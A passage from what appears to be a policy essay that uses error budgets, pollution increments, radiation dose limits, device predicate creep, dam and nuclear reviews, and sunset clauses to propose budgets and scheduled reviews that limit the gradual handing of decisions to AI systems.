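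These safeguards can still miss a small, permanent worsening. Suppose failures rise for good from 0.01 to 0.09 percent of requests. The burn rate is now 0.9, so no alarm goes off, and every four-week period ends with a tenth of the budget unspent. Over 13 such periods, a service with a million requests per period produces 11,700 errors instead of 1,300. The service still keeps its promise that 99.9 percent of requests will succeed, which is all the rule is meant to ensure. Limiting the deterioration would require a second budget that let the failure rate rise by only, say, 0.02 percentage points above its level on a fixed date.

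### Keeping clean air clean

US air pollution law has a second budget of this kind. National standards set a maximum concentration for each of several pollutants. Where the air is cleaner than the standards require, another rule limits how far pollution may rise above a baseline. In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this allowance the increment. The baseline is generally the concentration at the time of the first complete application to build or expand a major pollution source in the area.

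Suppose the national standard for a pollutant is 50 units and the air in a rural valley contains 10. The standard alone would let new factories make the air five times as dirty. An increment, or maximum allowed increase, of 17 would limit the pollution to 27. Actual increments vary by area. For fine particles, the Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments* lists a maximum increase in the annual average of 4 micrograms per cubic metre in ordinary (Class II) areas and only 1 in Class I areas, which include large national parks.

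An applicant has to show that its emissions, added to the other increases since the baseline, will stay within the increment. A tenth factory can therefore use only what the first nine have left. Nobody added up the changes this way when Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals.

In practice the budget has been much vaguer. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, found that officials rarely measured the baseline and wrote it down. Without a baseline they couldn't calculate a local ceiling, and Stensvaag found no such ceiling in almost 30 years of federal notices. Regulators relied on computer models of emissions instead. Companies had objected to the cost and delay of monitoring the air for a year before each application, and the EPA thought models were often good enough. A federal court ruled in 1979 that the law required monitoring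 data, but the EPA kept looking for ways to waive the requirement.

Stensvaag accepts that models are necessary for predicting what a new factory will do, but using them to establish how clean the air is now amounts to checking a forecast against itself. The legal scholar Craig Oren had pointed out that a company needs to know what its permit requires before it builds, and can't plan if later measurements keep changing the terms. Stensvaag's answer is to leave the first company's permit alone and make the next applicant start from the measured air quality. That seems a fair compromise, and it would keep the errors of one forecast from carrying over into the next.

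### Yearly and lifetime radiation doses

Dose limits for people who work with radiation restrict both the total dose over five years and the dose in any single year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends at most 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. A worker can therefore receive up to 100 mSv in each five-year period, but no more than half of that in one year.

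Because the five-year budget resets, a worker could receive no radiation for three years and then 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next. The worker would receive 200 mSv in four years without exceeding either limit. Applying the 100 mSv limit to every run of five consecutive years would prevent this.

The ICRP derived its yearly dose limit from a lifetime total. According to the Health Physics Society, the ICRP judged a dose of about 1,000 mSv over a working life to be tolerable, which is 20 mSv a year for 50 years. An American guideline, listed in Windows to the Universe's *Radiation Dose Limits (mSv) for the Rest of Us*, limits a person's lifetime dose to their age multiplied by 10 mSv. Somebody who started at 20 and received 20 mSv every year would reach that limit at 40, with 400 mSv, and could receive only 10 mSv a year from then on.

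Dose limits also apply to a person's total exposure from regulated sources, so dividing the work among several sources doesn't allow a larger total dose. Similarly, an air quality increment limits the total increase in pollution in an area, rather than the increase from each factory.

### Devices compared with their predecessors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits how much most new medical devices can differ from an earlier device, but not how much devices can change over many generations. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. If each device were 95 percent similar to its predicate, and the differences accumulated, a device seven generations later would be only about 70 percent similar to the original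 (0.95^7).

Researchers call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that helps identify where a tumour came from. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and the predicate of that software was a screening kit for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

Creep can also happen when manufacturers combine features. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe a metal hip implant whose maker took three characteristics from three different predicates. Each predicate seemed safe, but the combination went on sale without a clinical trial. The implant turned out to shed particles and was recalled.

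*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, only a few years old, but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 400 ancestors they found, 97 percent descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when the law did not yet require proof of safety. Of the 74 new meshes with a known predicate, 12 descended from three meshes recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Zargar and Carr couldn't tell how many of the 12 had inherited the flaws.

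Two studies looked at whether such ancestry predicts recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), led by Kushal Kadakia, examined Class I recalls, which the FDA reserves for defects likely to cause serious harm or death. Devices whose predicate had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. Alexander Everhart's team examined 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 and found that 11 percent had a Class I or II recall, FDAnews reported. Devices that cited a predicate with three or more ongoing recalls had an 81 percent higher risk of recall. But devices that cited older predicates had fewer recalls, according to MedTech Dive.

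These results show that problems cluster in families of devices, but not that risk grows with the number of steps. The finding on older predicates may even suggest the opposite, because an old predicate has a long safety record and citing it may skip several links in the chain. Devices outside these chains of comparison are recalled too. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved over the last decade had serious recalls (Craven 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*), though such devices are more dangerous to begin with.

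*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* suggests that the FDA's standard for equivalence may not have changed since 2003, judging by how closely the texts describing devices and their predicates matched. This is reassuring about individual clearances, but a constant standard limits only the change at each step, not the total change over many steps.

The FDA defends the procedure. In 2018 its leaders said they did not believe that devices relying on old predicates were unsafe, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway*. Shuren (2023), who ran the FDA's device centre, pointed out in *FDA Continues to Take Steps to Strengthen the Premarket Notification 510(k) Program* that the average application had more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The agency had considered publishing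 a list of devices with predicates more than ten years old, but Shuren explained that it turned to other measures because commenters had argued that an older device may have the best evidence of safety. It drafted advice that manufacturers choose predicates without unresolved safety problems, which it still listed as "Under Construction" in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

The law does fix the reference in one area. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, then make those changes without a new application each time. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has allowed only the version from before the changes to serve as a predicate, so changes made under a plan do not become the next product's starting point. A manufacturer could presumably still begin a new chain by getting the changed version cleared separately. The rule matters for AI because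 developers update it often. Innolitics' *2023 FDA Draft Guidance* (2023) notes on its updated page that the FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in 2024.

### How budgets fail

When a budget resets on a fixed date, people have a reason to time their use of it around the reset. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares two teams whose budgets reset each month. A team that overspends on the first day can't release anything for the rest of the month, while a team that overspends on the 28th may hardly notice. The paper recommends a rolling 30-day window, which treats both teams alike, though any overspending still drops out of the total after 30 days.

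People can also raise the limit. For example, lowering a reliability target from 99.9 to 99 percent allows ten times as many failures. Google describes the technical change as very simple once the people responsible for the service have agreed to it, so requiring their agreement is the only real protection against loosening the limit.

If a rule applies only to changes above a certain size, people can split a large change into small ones. US federal regulations (eCFR) let states exempt some expansions of older plants from the analysis of ordinary-area increments if they add less than 50 tons of a pollutant a year. Ten expansions of 49 tons would add 490 tons. Thurgood's policy partly addresses the same problem in software. It requires an investigation when a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget. To catch smaller incidents that add up, it also requires the team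 to put a remedy at the top of its next quarterly plan if one class of outage uses more than 20 percent of a quarter's budget.

Some exemptions are unavoidable, but their terms can limit how often they occur and how long they use up the budget. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", which lets product managers release an important feature during a freeze. To keep these rare, they treat each use as a failure that somebody has to investigate. The air rules let states ignore certain temporary increases in emissions, normally for no more than two years. The exemption can't be renewed, and emissions must afterwards return to their earlier level.

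A subtler way to get around the limit is to recalculate how much of the budget has been used. Stensvaag quotes an EPA notice from the 1980s that let applicants use as sophisticated a model "as would be needed to demonstrate" that they complied. Better models are welcome, but if people refine an estimate only when it goes against them, the remaining errors will mostly be in their favour.

The size of a budget is usually a judgement. No experiment showed that 1,000 mSv in a working life is acceptable and 1,100 is not. A budget can still be useful without marking the exact point of danger, because it forces a decision while there is still time to make one. But somebody has to check that the number suits the case. With a reliability target of 90 percent, for example, Google's one-hour alarm could never go off, because even a complete outage uses only 1.4 percent of the monthly budget in an hour.

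Finally, people may treat the limit as an entitlement. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Principles of Radiological Protection* says employers should keep reducing doses even when they are already below the limit. Hilton and colleagues, by contrast, treat an error budget as something for the team to use. Both views suit their subjects, because a radiation dose only harms the worker, while a software release that risks a few errors also brings improvements. Handing decisions to AI is more like releasing software, so a budget for it shouldn't assume that less delegation is always better.

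### What an AI delegation budget could limit

The share of decisions that people make is the obvious measure to budget, but it depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose staff make 90,000 of an agency's 100,000 decisions a year, and the agency then adds 20,000 new automated checks. The staff share falls from 90 to 75 percent, which exceeds a 10-point budget, even though staff decide as many cases as before. The agency would have to set a separate budget for each type of case, so that having staff decide a thousand more parking permits couldn't offset automating a thousand child custody decisions.

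Limiting the size of each payment that an AI system may make without approval does not limit its total spending. Eleven payments of $9,900 each fall under a $10,000 limit but add up to $108,900. A monthly cap on total spending prevents this, but managers may raise the cap gradually. If they raise it by 5 percent every month, a $100,000 cap grows to $579,000 in three years. A second rule could limit the cap to twice its original level, which would halt the increases in the 15th month unless a new decision allowed them.

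Permissions are the most exact of the three because the organisation grants them itself and can log each one. They include access to a database, the right to send messages outside the organisation, and the right to change records. A simple count can mislead because permissions that may be harmless separately, such as reading personal files and sending e-mail, can together allow a leak, much as the hip implant combined three features that had each seemed safe. The log should list which permissions each system holds together, and the right to grant further permissions should probably need separate approval every time.

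Whatever unit is used, the budget should belong to the organisation or the public service, not to each AI system. Otherwise every new system adds its own allowance, as each of Utah's prescribing pilots does. The FDA planned to issue final guidance in fiscal 2026 on pre-approved changes to medical devices. That guidance would similarly cover how far a product may change, not how much doctors hand over to it. Some of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as unsupervised AI spending, could become budgets if somebody recorded a starting level and set a limit.

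### When delegation helps

A budget allows avoidable errors if the AI system is better than the people it replaces. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, its staff get 5 percent of them wrong, and an AI system would get 2 percent wrong. Each percentage point of cases handed over would prevent 30 errors a year. Handing over half the cases at once would prevent 1,500 errors a year, or 7,500 in five years. If the agency could hand over only 2 points at the start of each year, up to a total of 10, it would prevent 900 errors in five years. The limits would therefore allow 6,600 more errors, such as wrongly refusing an applicant a benefit.

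But the agency doesn't know the AI system's error rate on the agency's cases until it has tried the system. If the rate turned out to be 8 percent, handing over half the cases would cause 1,500 extra errors in the first year, and the rate limit would keep that to 60. A rate limit is therefore most useful at the beginning, when the agency knows least. Good results are a reason to relax the rate limit, but a weaker reason to increase the total budget, because a low error rate doesn't show that the agency could still take the work back.

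The limit on total delegation should depend on how hard the delegation would be to reverse. An agency risks less by handing over more cases of a given type if it has kept trained staff and has shown in practice that they can take over those cases. It could have a higher limit for such cases and a low one for work that only the AI system would be able to do.

Exempting beneficial uses altogether is riskier. Radiation protection rules don't apply dose limits to patients' medical exposures, because a limit could prevent a useful diagnosis or treatment. Doctors have to justify each procedure instead. The same approach would suit a person who asks an AI system to translate a letter, but not an agency delegating its own decisions. Nearly everyone who proposes delegating a decision claims it will help, so an exemption for helpful delegation would soon cover nearly all delegation.

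A strict budget can also create a backlog. Hilton and colleagues warn that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and cause a run of failures when releases resume, as they see in the week after a holiday freeze. An agency that reaches its delegation budget may likewise have a queue of finished projects waiting for the budget to be raised, so the rate limit should stay in force when that happens.

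A large budget has the opposite problem, because nobody has a reason to check until it is nearly used up. If an agency hands over half a point a year, a 10-point budget lasts 20 years, and most of the people who set it will have left by then.

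## Reviewing on a fixed schedule

A periodic reassessment is a review required on set dates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It gives people a reason to check a 20-year budget before it is nearly gone. Because it doesn't depend on an alarm, it can also catch drift that is too slow or too noisy for a statistical test to detect. Reviewers can consider questions that sensor data can't settle, such as whether the staff could still do the work themselves. They can also compare the original design with what exists now, and may find that nobody has been measuring what matters.

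### How long an interval is safe

Let *M* be the margin at the last review and *r* the fastest drift that anyone can credibly expect. Let *R* be the response time, from the start of a review until its corrections take effect. In the worst case the drift begins the day after a review. It moves *rT* by the next review, *T* later, and another *rR* before anyone stops it. The system stays out of danger if *r*(*T* + *R*) is no more than *M*, so

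longest safe interval = *M*/*r* − *R*

Suppose people make 90 percent of an agency's decisions, and the agency believes it could not recover if their share fell below 60 percent, a margin of 30 points. At 16 points a year, the rate of the five-year decline considered earlier, the share would fall that far in 22.5 months. If hiring and training staff takes a year, the reviews can be at most 10.5 months apart.

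The safe interval between reviews gets shorter as the margin shrinks, so the agency should recalculate it after every review. Once the share is down to 75 percent, the remaining 15 points would last just over 11 months, which is less than the response time, so no schedule would be safe. The agency would then have to slow the drift, or keep trained staff in reserve so that it could respond faster.

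The choice of *r* matters a lot. At the average wear rate, the jackscrew nut on the Alaska Airlines aircraft that crashed had more than 5,000 flight hours left after its last check. At the fastest rate the manufacturer had reported, it had about 1,000. The next check was due in 9,550 flight hours. The manufacturer's report predated a change of materials, but fast wear was still plausible given later cases.

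The formula also assumes that the review notices the drift. If the system has to survive one failed review, two intervals must fit into the same time:

longest safe interval = (*M*/*r* − *R*)/2

For the agency with a 30-point margin, that is a little over five months.

Nobody knows *M* for human influence over an economy or a state, but the formula can still be used in reverse to find the margin a given schedule needs. A yearly review with a year-long response is safe only if the margin is at least two years of drift at the fastest rate, or 32 points in the agency's case. People who choose a yearly schedule are assuming a margin of that size, even if they haven't calculated it.

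### Nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the main international guidance on periodic reviews of nuclear plants. Its *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25, 2013) describes a comprehensive review, typically carried out every ten years. The agency has since sent member states a draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, which explains the reasoning at more length.

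Plants already routinely review individual modifications and carry out special reviews after major events. According to the draft, these reviews are generally not comprehensive enough. Within ten years, equipment ages, experienced staff leave, managers reorganise, the plant's surroundings change, and many modifications may add up to a problem that none of them caused alone. If reviews were more than ten years apart, important problems could be discovered later, and the people who remember the previous review might be gone.

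The draft divides the review into 14 "safety factors". Some are physical, such as the plant's design and the ageing of its parts, while others cover the organisation, its safety culture and its emergency planning. The operator has to assess all the findings together, including how they affect one another. Before the review starts, the operator and the regulator agree on the review's scope and the applicable standards, which makes it harder to choose a lenient standard after seeing the results.

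Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as with the conditions of its licence. A plant that hasn't changed can therefore fall short once engineers learn more about the hazards. Comparing with current standards is stricter than using a fixed reference as long as standards improve, but standards can also loosen, as the jackscrew lubrication standard did. A good review needs both the original reference and the current standard.

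The whole process can take up to three years. If a plant relied on the ten-yearly review alone, the formula would require margins that last 13 years even in the worst case, which is why the IAEA treats it as an addition to routine reviews. The draft also rejects setting the interval by refuelling cycles, because they have little to do with how fast safety can change.

Some countries prefer a rolling programme that deals with each issue as it arises. The draft accepts this if the programme achieves the same objectives, and mentions the advantage that the operator doesn't have to make many corrections at once. The risk is that nobody ever has to assess the changes together. Under any schedule, an operator can also fail to act on what a review finds, a problem that became notorious after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

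### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest dam in the United States. On 7 February 2017, water rushing down its main spillway, a long concrete chute, got under the concrete and lifted part of it away. The water then tore into the weak rock beneath. Operators reduced the flow, the lake rose, and water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below eroded so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

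The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, and the state and federal regulators inspected it regularly, according to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the incident. Larger reviews took place about every five years from 1973 to 2014. In 2004, 2009 and 2014, teams of specialists also listed ways the dam might fail.

The warning signs appeared soon after the spillway was built. Its concrete cracked above the drainpipes, and far more water than expected came out of the drains. In 1969 an inspection report called these flows "mystifying". Later inspectors kept recording the same cracks and flows, but with little or no concern, because everyone had come to regard them as normal. The department repaired the chute five times. It treated the last two repairs, in 2009 and 2013, as routine maintenance and did not submit them to the regulators.

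Many inspectors saw the chute only from a deck at the top, where the steep section is out of view. The forensic team didn't think inspectors should have looked more closely or more often, because a closer look would have revealed only more of the cracking they already accepted. More frequent reviews don't help if reviewers can't recognise what they find.

The five-year reviews went deeper, but they tended to focus on what had changed since the previous review. A weakness from construction may hardly change in five years. The team found no record that anyone had ever examined the design, construction and performance of the chute's concrete slab in detail.

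The department's files contained much of what such a review would have needed. In 1962 its geologists had described areas of deeply weathered rock and warned that it would erode. In the early to mid-2000s, outside groups used the original records to question the safety of the emergency spillway. The department replied in a 2005 memo that the bedrock would not erode, although the attached borehole logs showed deep weathering. The federal regulator received the memo and apparently didn't notice the contradiction. A 2009 department study assumed 3 to 4 feet of erodible material on the hillside, while a table in the same study listed soil and weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.

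In 2014 the specialists considered a failure much like the one that happened three years later. They ruled it out because they trusted the rock and were looking for failures that would release the reservoir uncontrollably. They may also have mistaken year-old repairs for five-year-old ones and concluded that the repairs were lasting well.

There were about nine reviews between 1973 and 2014, at five-year intervals. Together they were not much more likely to find the weakness than a single review, because reviewers inherited their predecessors' mistaken assumptions about the rock. If each review had had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the weakness, the chance that all nine would miss it would have been 0.7^9, or about 4 percent.

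The forensic team declined to blame any one person or organisation, but Robert Bea, an engineer who led a separate analysis, concluded that the state and federal overseers had been negligent, KQED reported. The forensic team recommended periodic reviews that start from complete original records, reach their own conclusions instead of relying on earlier ones, and involve specialists in each part of the structure. It thinks such a review would probably have found the problem. That is plausible, though the 2014 specialists identified the hazard and still dismissed it. A panel on the federal regulator's role also proposed changes to the five-year reviews (FERC, 2018).

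### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. After an ordinary review, the law stays in force if nobody acts. A sunset clause reverses that default, so in principle the law's supporters have to make their case again.

Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, doubted that this reversal achieves much. Agencies and interest groups that benefit from a rule have expertise and a strong motive to organise as its end date approaches, while its opponents seldom have equally powerful allies. Reviewers also tend to ask whether a rule achieves its own goals, and less often how it burdens everyone else. The study was about the burden of regulation, but an AI system could have the same advantage. The department that uses it and the company that sells it would present figures on speed and savings,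 while nobody might raise the gradual loss of human influence.

Lawmakers can give a renewal little scrutiny, as they have with some British anti-terrorism laws. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. In 2016, a House of Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering a five-year extension of a set of restrictions on suspects. One member complained that he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked but had not.

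A temporary power in Australia has lasted for 23 years. A 2003 law allowed the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to compel people to answer questions and have them detained for up to seven days. Its three-year sunset clause won over the opposition, which called the law a test run. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) describes what followed. After three years, Parliament renewed the powers for ten more, although the reviewing committee had recommended five. In 2012 the official monitor of security laws found no scenario, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power, which ASIO had never used. Parliament adopted one of the monitor's six recommendations to restrict the questioning power, and in 2014 it extended both powers again, before the next scheduled review.

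Parliament repealed the detention power in 2020, eight years after the monitor's report, but kept compulsory questioning. In 2025, shortly before the questioning power was due to expire, the government proposed extending it by 18 months. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security chose not to take evidence on the bill, citing its limited effect and the lack of time, according to its *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025). In August 2026, Parliament expanded the power and renewed it for another three years, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* reports. A plan to make it permanent failed, so it will still expire unless Parliament renews it again.

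Other evidence is more favourable. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws in his study had expired. Some may have expired because they had served their purpose, which would be little evidence of the quality of the reviews. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 US states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation.

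A study of about 60 years of state data by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt associates sunset laws with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years. That figure is hard to believe, and it shrinks a lot when poorly matched states are left out of the comparison. The study is more useful on timing, because it suggests how reviews can themselves become routine. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt explains that gains taper off about five years after adoption. He suggests that the first reviews clear out a backlog of weak programmes, and that agencies then learn how to survive them.

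Expiry also has to be a real possibility. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that it lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after renewal talks collapsed over a presidential appointment. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay valid until they expire. The court reportedly granted the latest for one year in March 2026, so collection can continue into 2027.

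In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a continuing argument over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications. The deadline gave the critics some leverage but didn't produce a calm assessment of the programme. Because of the transition period, Congress could miss the deadline without an immediate loss of intelligence.

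### Making a review more than a formality

Oroville's reviewers mostly looked for changes since the last review. Comparing the spillway with its first recorded condition would have been better but not sufficient, because the concrete cracked almost immediately. Comparing it with the design would have revealed more, because the drains were meant to collect groundwater but instead carried water that had leaked through the slab. Reviewers of an AI system likewise need to know what people were meant to be able to do when the organisation approved it, such as refuse a recommendation or take the work back. If they compare the system only with its first measurements, they could miss a fault that was there from the start.

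New reviewers are less likely to accept an old assumption, but replacing everyone loses the knowledge the IAEA wants to keep. One compromise is to keep a few people from the last review and have the newcomers study the original records and write down their own conclusions before reading anyone else's. This duplicates some work, and it fails if all the reviewers use the same AI model to summarise the files, because they would share its mistakes, much as Oroville's reviewers shared a belief about the rock.

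Requiring a system to end unless its renewal is justified works only if people can manage without it. Utah's acne pilot can credibly end in October 2027 because doctors still know how to treat acne. An agency whose staff can no longer decide cases will renew its AI system whatever the review finds. To check that its staff still can, an agency could have them decide some cases without the system before each expiry date. It could also copy the transition rule for Section 702, letting the system finish the cases it has already started but take no new ones. The conditions for renewal should be written down from the beginning and include how much influence people have kept. Otherwise the debate will be about speed and savings. Quandt advises legislatures to require a vote for renewal and avoid automatic extensions.

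Publishing the evidence some weeks before the decision would help with the problem British legislators complained about. Publishing the underlying records matters more than publishing the conclusions. At Oroville, the outsiders who read the original reports asked a better question than the official reviewers did. Publication does not guarantee action, since the Australian monitor's findings were public and Parliament ignored most of them. Some records on security or individual cases have to stay confidential, but an independent reviewer can still see them.

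### The reviews that AI rules require

AI developers already have many review duties, both in law and under their own safety frameworks. The table lists the main ones and gives the version date of each company's framework, because companies revise these documents often.

| Rule | Interval | Subject | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: providers of high-risk systems | Continuous monitoring, no fixed review date | How each system performs in use | The Act's requirements |
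| EU AI Act: European Commission | Yearly for the lists of banned and high-risk uses, every four years for the Act as a whole | Whether the law needs changing | The existing law |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | At least yearly for a developer's framework, generally every six months for reports on its most capable models | Large-scale ("systemic") risks from models | The developer's criteria for acceptable risk |
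| California's SB 53 | At least yearly | The developer's framework for catastrophic risk | The developer's thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yearly, from 2027 | The developer's safety framework | The developer's thresholds |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Risk report every three to six months | Catastrophic risks from its models | Capability and risk thresholds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tied mainly to new models | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | "High" and "Critical" capability levels |
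| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Tied mainly to new models | Misuse, harmful manipulation and misalignment | "Critical capability levels" |

None of these rules requires anyone to check how much influence people still have over the AI systems in use at set intervals. The EU AI Act comes closest. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on jobs or public benefits, so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Since providers must monitor whether their systems still meet the Act's requirements, a strict regulator could ask them for evidence that the oversight still works. But the Act doesn't require planted errors or any other measure of whether overseers change the outcome.

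In July 2026 the EU delayed these duties through an amending regulation, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises. They will now apply to most high-risk systems from December 2027, and to those built into regulated products from August 2028.

The Commission's evaluation could in principle consider the total effect of many systems, but it happens only every four years. The July amendment then took about eight months to go from proposal to law, which was fast. At 16 percentage points a year, the share of decisions made by people in the earlier example could fall by 75 points, from 90 percent to 15 percent, in the four years and eight months before a correction took effect. The Commission can act sooner, as it did with the amendment, but something other than the schedule has to prompt it to look.

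The EU's voluntary code of practice requires developers who follow it to assess "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agency with a working off switch could easily pass that test even if its staff approved everything the model proposed. The code also tells developers to consider further risks, such as risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. A developer could choose to report on gradual disempowerment as one of these further risks.

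California's law is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of human influence spread over thousands of offices and several years involves no such incident, so a developer could review its framework every year, as the law requires, without considering that loss. Developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, every three months by default, but these too concern catastrophic risk.

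New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that they must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could help someone connect small incidents in different places, but developers would still file a report only after an incident.

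Under their frameworks, the companies assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate for that. This is a sensible way to look for sudden, severe harm, but it can't detect a loss of influence that comes from how customers use a model whose abilities haven't changed. The developer may also know little about that use. An agency or firm that hands decisions to a model is in a better position to review the effect on its own staff.

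The AI Act does require some of these users, public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe the human oversight in that assessment. After that, they must update the assessment when they consider that something in it has changed, but during a slow drift they may never decide that anything has.

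## Getting a slow warning acted on

Reviews and statistical tests can only produce a warning. Someone then has to act on it, which usually means spending money or interrupting work that seems to be going well. People often don't act on warnings about slow hazards, even when the warnings are accurate and reach the right people.

### Attention and threat

Boin and colleagues describe creeping crises, in which the threat and the attention it gets develop separately. Voters, journalists and politicians can deal with only so many problems at once, and a problem that is slightly worse than last year rarely displaces another. It often takes a dramatic event to draw attention to such a problem. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, when it had already been killing Americans for years.

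Officials also have their own reasons to hesitate. A leader who declares a creeping crisis takes responsibility for it and may be asked why nobody acted sooner, while one who keeps quiet may have left office before the worst happens. The losses from acting early, such as a cancelled project, are also easier to see than a harm that was prevented.

People may also depend on whatever produces the threat. Boin and colleagues mention cheap antibiotics and cars that emit carbon, and suggest that a society may recognise a creeping crisis but choose to live with it, responding only to occasional outbreaks.

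The researchers don't conclude that governments should always act early. Some problems go away, and a government that takes drastic measures against an uncertain threat can lose trust it will need later. They base most of this on existing theories of politics and offer it as a starting point for studies, but their 2021 book adds case studies.

### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics faster when people use the drugs carelessly. In the book edited by Boin and colleagues, Alina Engström describes doctors prescribing antibiotics just in case and farmers giving them to livestock to speed up growth. Meanwhile, drug companies moved on to more profitable products, and nobody discovered a new class of antibacterial drugs between 1987 and 2011.

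Governments were warned repeatedly about antimicrobial resistance. The World Health Organization (WHO) passed a resolution on it in 1998, and the G7, the United Nations and the G20 all took it up between 2015 and 2017. A review commissioned by the British government estimated in 2016 that resistance was killing 700,000 people a year and could kill 10 million a year by 2050. Engström nevertheless found that few national governments, rich ones included, had responded meaningfully.

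Outbreaks did lead to action, but local leaders usually lost interest once they had contained one. Israel was an exception. In 2006 a resistant strain of *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, spread through its health care system. The health ministry had no means of detecting it, so specialists began to meet regularly, share data and discuss what to do. One of them later advised the WHO on guidelines for such bacteria.

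Responsibility is also spread across doctors, patients, farmers, drug companies and regulators. Each contributes to the problem and none can solve it alone, so a general warning doesn't give anyone in particular a task. The book's cases were chosen to illustrate the concept, so they can't show how often slow warnings succeed.

### Six weeks in early 2020

The Netherlands and Sweden both had people clearly in charge of epidemics but still reacted late to Covid-19, as Engström, Marte Luesink and Arjen Boin describe in another chapter of the book. Experts in both countries were following the new virus by the second week of January 2020. On 27 January the Dutch health minister placed it in the legal category for the most dangerous diseases, which gave the minister far-reaching powers. Sweden took the equivalent step on 1 February. But the first national restrictions came on 12 March in the Netherlands,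 45 days after the classification, and on 11 March in Sweden, 39 days after.

The legal trigger had worked in time. It gave officials the power to act, but nothing required them to use it or explain why they hadn't.

The chapter suggests four reasons for the delay. The experts didn't really expect an epidemic like China's at home. Jacco Wallinga, who led disease modelling at the Dutch public health institute, recalled the reaction to the first Chinese data: "This looks like a measurement error". The experts also followed the WHO's guidance, and there was little evidence at the time for closing schools or banning large events. Finally, they doubted that the public would accept strict measures. Jaap van Dissel, who headed the Dutch expert team, said later that he could not have "sold" the cancellation of carnival.

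The fourth reason was that both countries trusted their preparations, which they could have tested. They planned to contain the virus by testing patients and tracing their contacts, and the Dutch had quickly controlled earlier outbreaks such as SARS. In March 2020 the Dutch local health offices could not keep up with the work, and neither country could test enough people. Both gave up general contact tracing on 12 March. Success against small outbreaks was weak evidence that the same plan would work against a large one.

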